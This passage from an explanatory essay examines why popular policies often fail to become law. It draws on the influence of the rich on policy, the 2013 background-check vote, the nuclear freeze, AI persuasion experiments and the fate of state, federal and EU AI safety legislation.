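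*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used a simpler method and counted how often middle-income and rich people got the outcome they wanted. Majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich won 53% of the time and the middle 47%. The rich did have some advantage in getting changes made, as 37% of the changes that only they wanted happened, compared with 26% of those that only the middle wanted.

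The newest criticism concerns an analysis in Gilens' book. To separate the groups' influence, he looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026) that this step produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

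| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 40% |

Among proposals that the rich like more than the poor do, those with 20 percentage points more support from the poor are 10 points more likely to be enacted. The same is true among proposals that the poor like more. But when the two groups of proposals are combined, the average chance of enactment is 40% at every level of support from the poor, so the poor seem to have no influence.

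The example also doesn't prove that the poor have any influence. Suppose that support among the rich is always 20 points higher or lower than among the poor. Legislators who listened only to the rich would then produce exactly the same four chances of success. Enns accepts that Gilens' data can't show which income group has more influence, but he finds that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for interest groups.

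In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changed much, since the rich still seem to get their way more often. Enns replied that people at the 90th percentile are not the very rich. A family at that level earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers might earn together. Billionaires may well have far more influence, but these surveys include too few of them to tell.

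Even if these criticisms are right, policies with broad support often don't become law, including those the affluent support. Bashir calculated that when at least 80% of people at the 90th income percentile wanted a change, it happened 52% of the time, compared with 47% for people with average incomes. Something other than disagreement between rich and poor must be stopping many popular proposals.

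### Background checks in the Senate

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate voted on wider background checks for gun buyers. The proposal by senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey covered sales online and at gun shows but exempted in-person private sales, according to The Washington Times (2013). Senators voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal failed because Senate rules required 60 votes. The majority leader, Harry Reid, supported the proposal but voted no as a procedural step.

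Supporters of expanded background checks for gun sales pointed to polls in which about 90% of Americans favoured background checks, but gun control in general had less support. WGBH's *Senate rejects expanded background checks for gun sales* (2013) mentions another poll, taken that week, in which only 49% wanted stricter gun laws.

Support for the measure itself was in between. In Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013), conducted about a week after the vote, 65% of people said the Senate should have passed it, and 29% disagreed. Support was therefore about 25 points lower than the original figure when the question concerned an actual bill. Some people may have disliked the bill's details or known which party was behind it. But supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

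Toomey's background check amendment failed in the Senate, and he complained that outside groups had mischaracterised it, according to WHYY's *Toomey background check amendment fails in Senate*. But an amendment addressing gun owners' concerns passed in the same debate. It would withhold some police funding from governments that released sensitive information about law-abiding gun owners, according to PBS's *Senate blocks expanded gun sale background checks*.

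The House of Representatives passed broader background checks in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on either bill. In 2022, after another school shooting, Congress passed a narrower law that included extra checks on buyers under 21. The law took nine years and did much less than most people had said they wanted.

### The nuclear freeze

The closest historical parallel to a proposed AI pause is the nuclear freeze. In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls over the next few years usually found that about 70% or more of Americans supported the idea.

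Many of these people also acted on their views. In June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to oppose the nuclear arms race. That November, voters approved nuclear freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot.

The House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a nonbinding one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after opponents had weakened it with amendments. Later that month the House voted to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. A year later Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

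Americans' support for a nuclear freeze also depended on its terms. In a 1982 poll by the New York Times and CBS News, 72% backed a freeze, but most people opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. Reagan argued that a freeze would do that, much as opponents of AI rules now say the rules would help China. He also proposed reducing nuclear weapons instead of freezing them, so people who feared nuclear war could support him without giving up their concern.

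In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed, because Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power two years earlier. Public alarm may have pushed Reagan towards arms control even though the movement's proposal failed.

### Support that politicians can safely ignore

Politicians can ignore a majority with few consequences when an issue has low salience, meaning that few people will base their vote on it. Lax and Phillips found that state law matched public opinion more often on issues that attracted more attention, but there were still many mismatches. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of immigration and health care, confirmed that such mismatches persist.

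In the referendum study, however, Matsusaka found that legislators were no more likely to vote with their district when the media covered an issue heavily or when they held a competitive seat. One possible reason is that every law in the study was controversial enough to prompt a petition campaign after it passed, so few were obscure.

Many people have been alarmed about AI, but it has not been a high priority for voters. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues in the poll that Jain described, and nearly half of the Californians polled in July 2024 said a legislator's support for SB 1047 wouldn't affect their vote.

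SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts an October 2025 survey, in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, with a London march in February 2026. About 300 people came to the march, which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The article also notes that AI was missing from Gallup's list of national worries, but Gallup asks people to rate a fixed list of problems, so nobody could have added AI. A small march doesn't show that people disbelieve what they tell pollsters, because someone can think a danger is real and see no useful way to respond to it.

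### Changing minds and getting people to act

Persuading more people that a danger is real may not make more of them act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 14,779 British adults. An AI model tried to persuade some of them to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

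The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies.

Giving people information was one of the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that combined all the others. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

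The experiment doesn't rule out a correlation. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, and with eight strategies, from about −0.6 to 0.8. All the strategies increased signing by fairly similar amounts, which also makes a correlation harder to detect. And because the experiment compared strategies rather than individuals, it doesn't show that a person's beliefs are unrelated to what they do.

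If the result applies to AI, campaigners could raise the average probability people give for an AI catastrophe without generating more letters to Congress. They might achieve more by asking people who are already worried to do something specific. For the same reason, a rebuttal that reassures undecided people could have no effect on the most active supporters of AI rules.

### Organised opponents and institutional hurdles

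Opponents of a popular law often have more at stake than its supporters. A safety rule might cost an AI company millions of dollars but lower each person's risk only slightly. The company therefore has good reason to hire lobbyists, while most people have little reason to follow the bill.

Ordinary citizens can also be intense opponents. In a Pew survey from January 2013, 23% of people who prioritised gun rights had donated to an organisation involved in gun policy, compared with 5% of those who prioritised gun control. A senator who judged public opinion by letters and donations would have seen much more opposition to background checks than the polls showed.

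Such opponents have several chances to stop a bill. Congressional committees can refuse to consider it, and 41 of the 100 senators can usually block it with a filibuster, as opponents of background checks did. If the bill passes but the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

Even modest obstacles add up. Suppose a bill has an 85% chance of clearing each of five stages: a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, the Senate filibuster and the president. If the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is

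0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

which happens to be close to Gilens' estimate for proposals with 80% support. Real stages aren't independent, since a bill that many legislators like will tend to do well at all of them. But the example shows that popular bills can fail about half the time without any single stage being very hostile.

### Agreement on a goal but not on a text

Pollsters usually ask about a general idea, while legislators vote on a detailed bill. Matsusaka gives this as a reason to measure opinion with referendums, in which voters vote on the actual law.

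People who want AI companies to meet independent safety standards may disagree about who should write the standards, which companies they should cover, what the penalty should be, and whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws. Each choice can reduce support. If 86% favour the idea and each of these four choices loses a tenth of the remaining supporters, only 56% will back the finished bill (86 × 0.9⁴). Legislators can be just as divided, and those who prefer no law can then vote against each version while claiming to support the goal.

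### Politicians who misjudge opinion, or disregard it

Some politicians don't know what their constituents want. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked thousands of candidates for state legislatures to estimate opinion in their districts. Candidates from both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were, and Republicans were further off than Democrats. One explanation is that conservatives contacted politicians more often.

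Better information about constituents' opinions can change how legislators vote. Before a 2008 vote on a tax rebate in New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave a randomly chosen half of legislators the results of a survey in their own district. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished.

But many mismatches reflect legislators' own views rather than mistakes. Matsusaka found that when legislators' ideology conflicted with the majority opinion in their district, they followed their ideology 72% of the time. Voters seem to get their way mostly by electing people who already agree with them, not by threatening to remove those who don't. This is harder with AI, because few voters have chosen a candidate based on the candidate's views on it, and until recently a candidate's party was a poor guide to those views.

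### State AI laws that passed, and one that didn't

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 by about three to one in both houses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, Newsom said the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden any governor in more than four decades.

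A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, by the same author. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The new law, SB 53, dropped several parts of SB 1047, but popularity didn't determine which ones. In the July 2024 poll, 73% of Californians supported an emergency shutdown requirement, but SB 53 doesn't contain one. It also leaves out the earlier bill's specific rules on liability for catastrophic harm. The least popular part of SB 1047, a new state regulator, is gone too, and incident reports go to an existing emergency office instead. The final law mostly reflects what the governor would sign and what at least some companies would accept, including Anthropic, which endorsed it.

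New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 by large majorities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Public concern probably helped keep these bills alive, though there is no direct evidence of this. A politician who expected the issue to disappear might have seen no reason to compromise. The governors were also responding to expert advice and pressure from companies, and both laws differed from what their sponsors first proposed.

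### Washington's attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate later tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child-safety groups. A proposed five-year compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

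Senators were less united than the lopsided vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. Still, the result matched public opinion. An Institute for Family Studies poll had found voters opposed the moratorium by about three to one, although the institute was campaigning against it.

This time the obstacles to legislation helped the public, because people who wanted to keep state AI laws only had to stop Congress from acting. They also had organised allies, such as state officials who wanted to enforce their own laws and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations. So the case doesn't show that public opinion alone would have been enough.

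Supporters of a national rule tried again late in 2025 but failed to add one to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered burdensome, and threatening to withhold some federal funding. A president can't repeal state laws, but the order didn't need a vote in Congress. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national framework to override state AI laws.

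Congress can act quickly on AI when the harm is familiar and almost nobody defends it. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Trump signed it the next month.

Nothing similar has happened with AI catastrophe. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause development of the most advanced models. According to SmarterArticles, the bill's penalties are modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons.

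As of early December 2026, Congress doesn't appear to have passed any general safety law for the most powerful AI models, or a law overriding the states' rules. Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Trump opposes slowing AI development and can still veto bills, even though 67% of Americans disapproved of his performance on AI in an AP-NORC poll reported by Fortune.

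### Europe's delayed rules

Lawmakers can also delay parts of a law after passing it. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

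The European Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply properly because the technical standards weren't ready, and industry had also pressed for a delay. The postponed rules are mostly about fairness and everyday safety. The act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so the delay isn't a retreat from regulating catastrophic risks from AI. It does show how a law can be weakened in ways that few voters will notice. The same amendment banned AI apps that create fake nude images, which is a much easier issue for the public to follow.

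### Shallow support or real obstacles

This record could mean that support for AI rules is shallow, and that people who like the idea when a pollster mentions it would lose interest if they had to consider a particular bill or give up something else for it. It could also mean that public support is reasonably firm, but that vetoes, lobbying and legislative rules would stop many AI bills.

Both readings predict that a bill will fail, so its failure doesn't distinguish them. Better evidence comes from public opinion when the bill fails and from the results when voters decide directly. The 65% support Gallup found for background checks suggests that obstacles were decisive in the Senate. But when Maine and Nevada put background checks to a public vote, only about half of voters said Yes, so support in those states was softer than the national polls had suggested.

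SB 1047 fits the second reading better. In the joint poll in September 2024, most Californians still supported the bill after reading some of the opponents' arguments, and a single official, Governor Newsom, vetoed it that month. However, support had weakened when people heard more arguments and learned who opposed the bill. Few seemed to care enough about it to punish Newsom, so a veto carried little political risk.

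The superintelligence bill fits the first reading better. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, fewer than a third of Americans chose a halt when they could choose a slowdown instead. The bill goes further than most people's first choice, so it won't necessarily have the support of everyone who is worried about AI, and its failure wouldn't show that Congress defied the public.

Federal safety standards are harder to judge. They have 86% support in polls, and the president's opposition and the filibuster would be enough to explain why there is no law. But no federal standards bill has yet faced a long, well-funded opposition campaign like the one that reduced support for food labels in California, so nobody knows how much of that support would remain.
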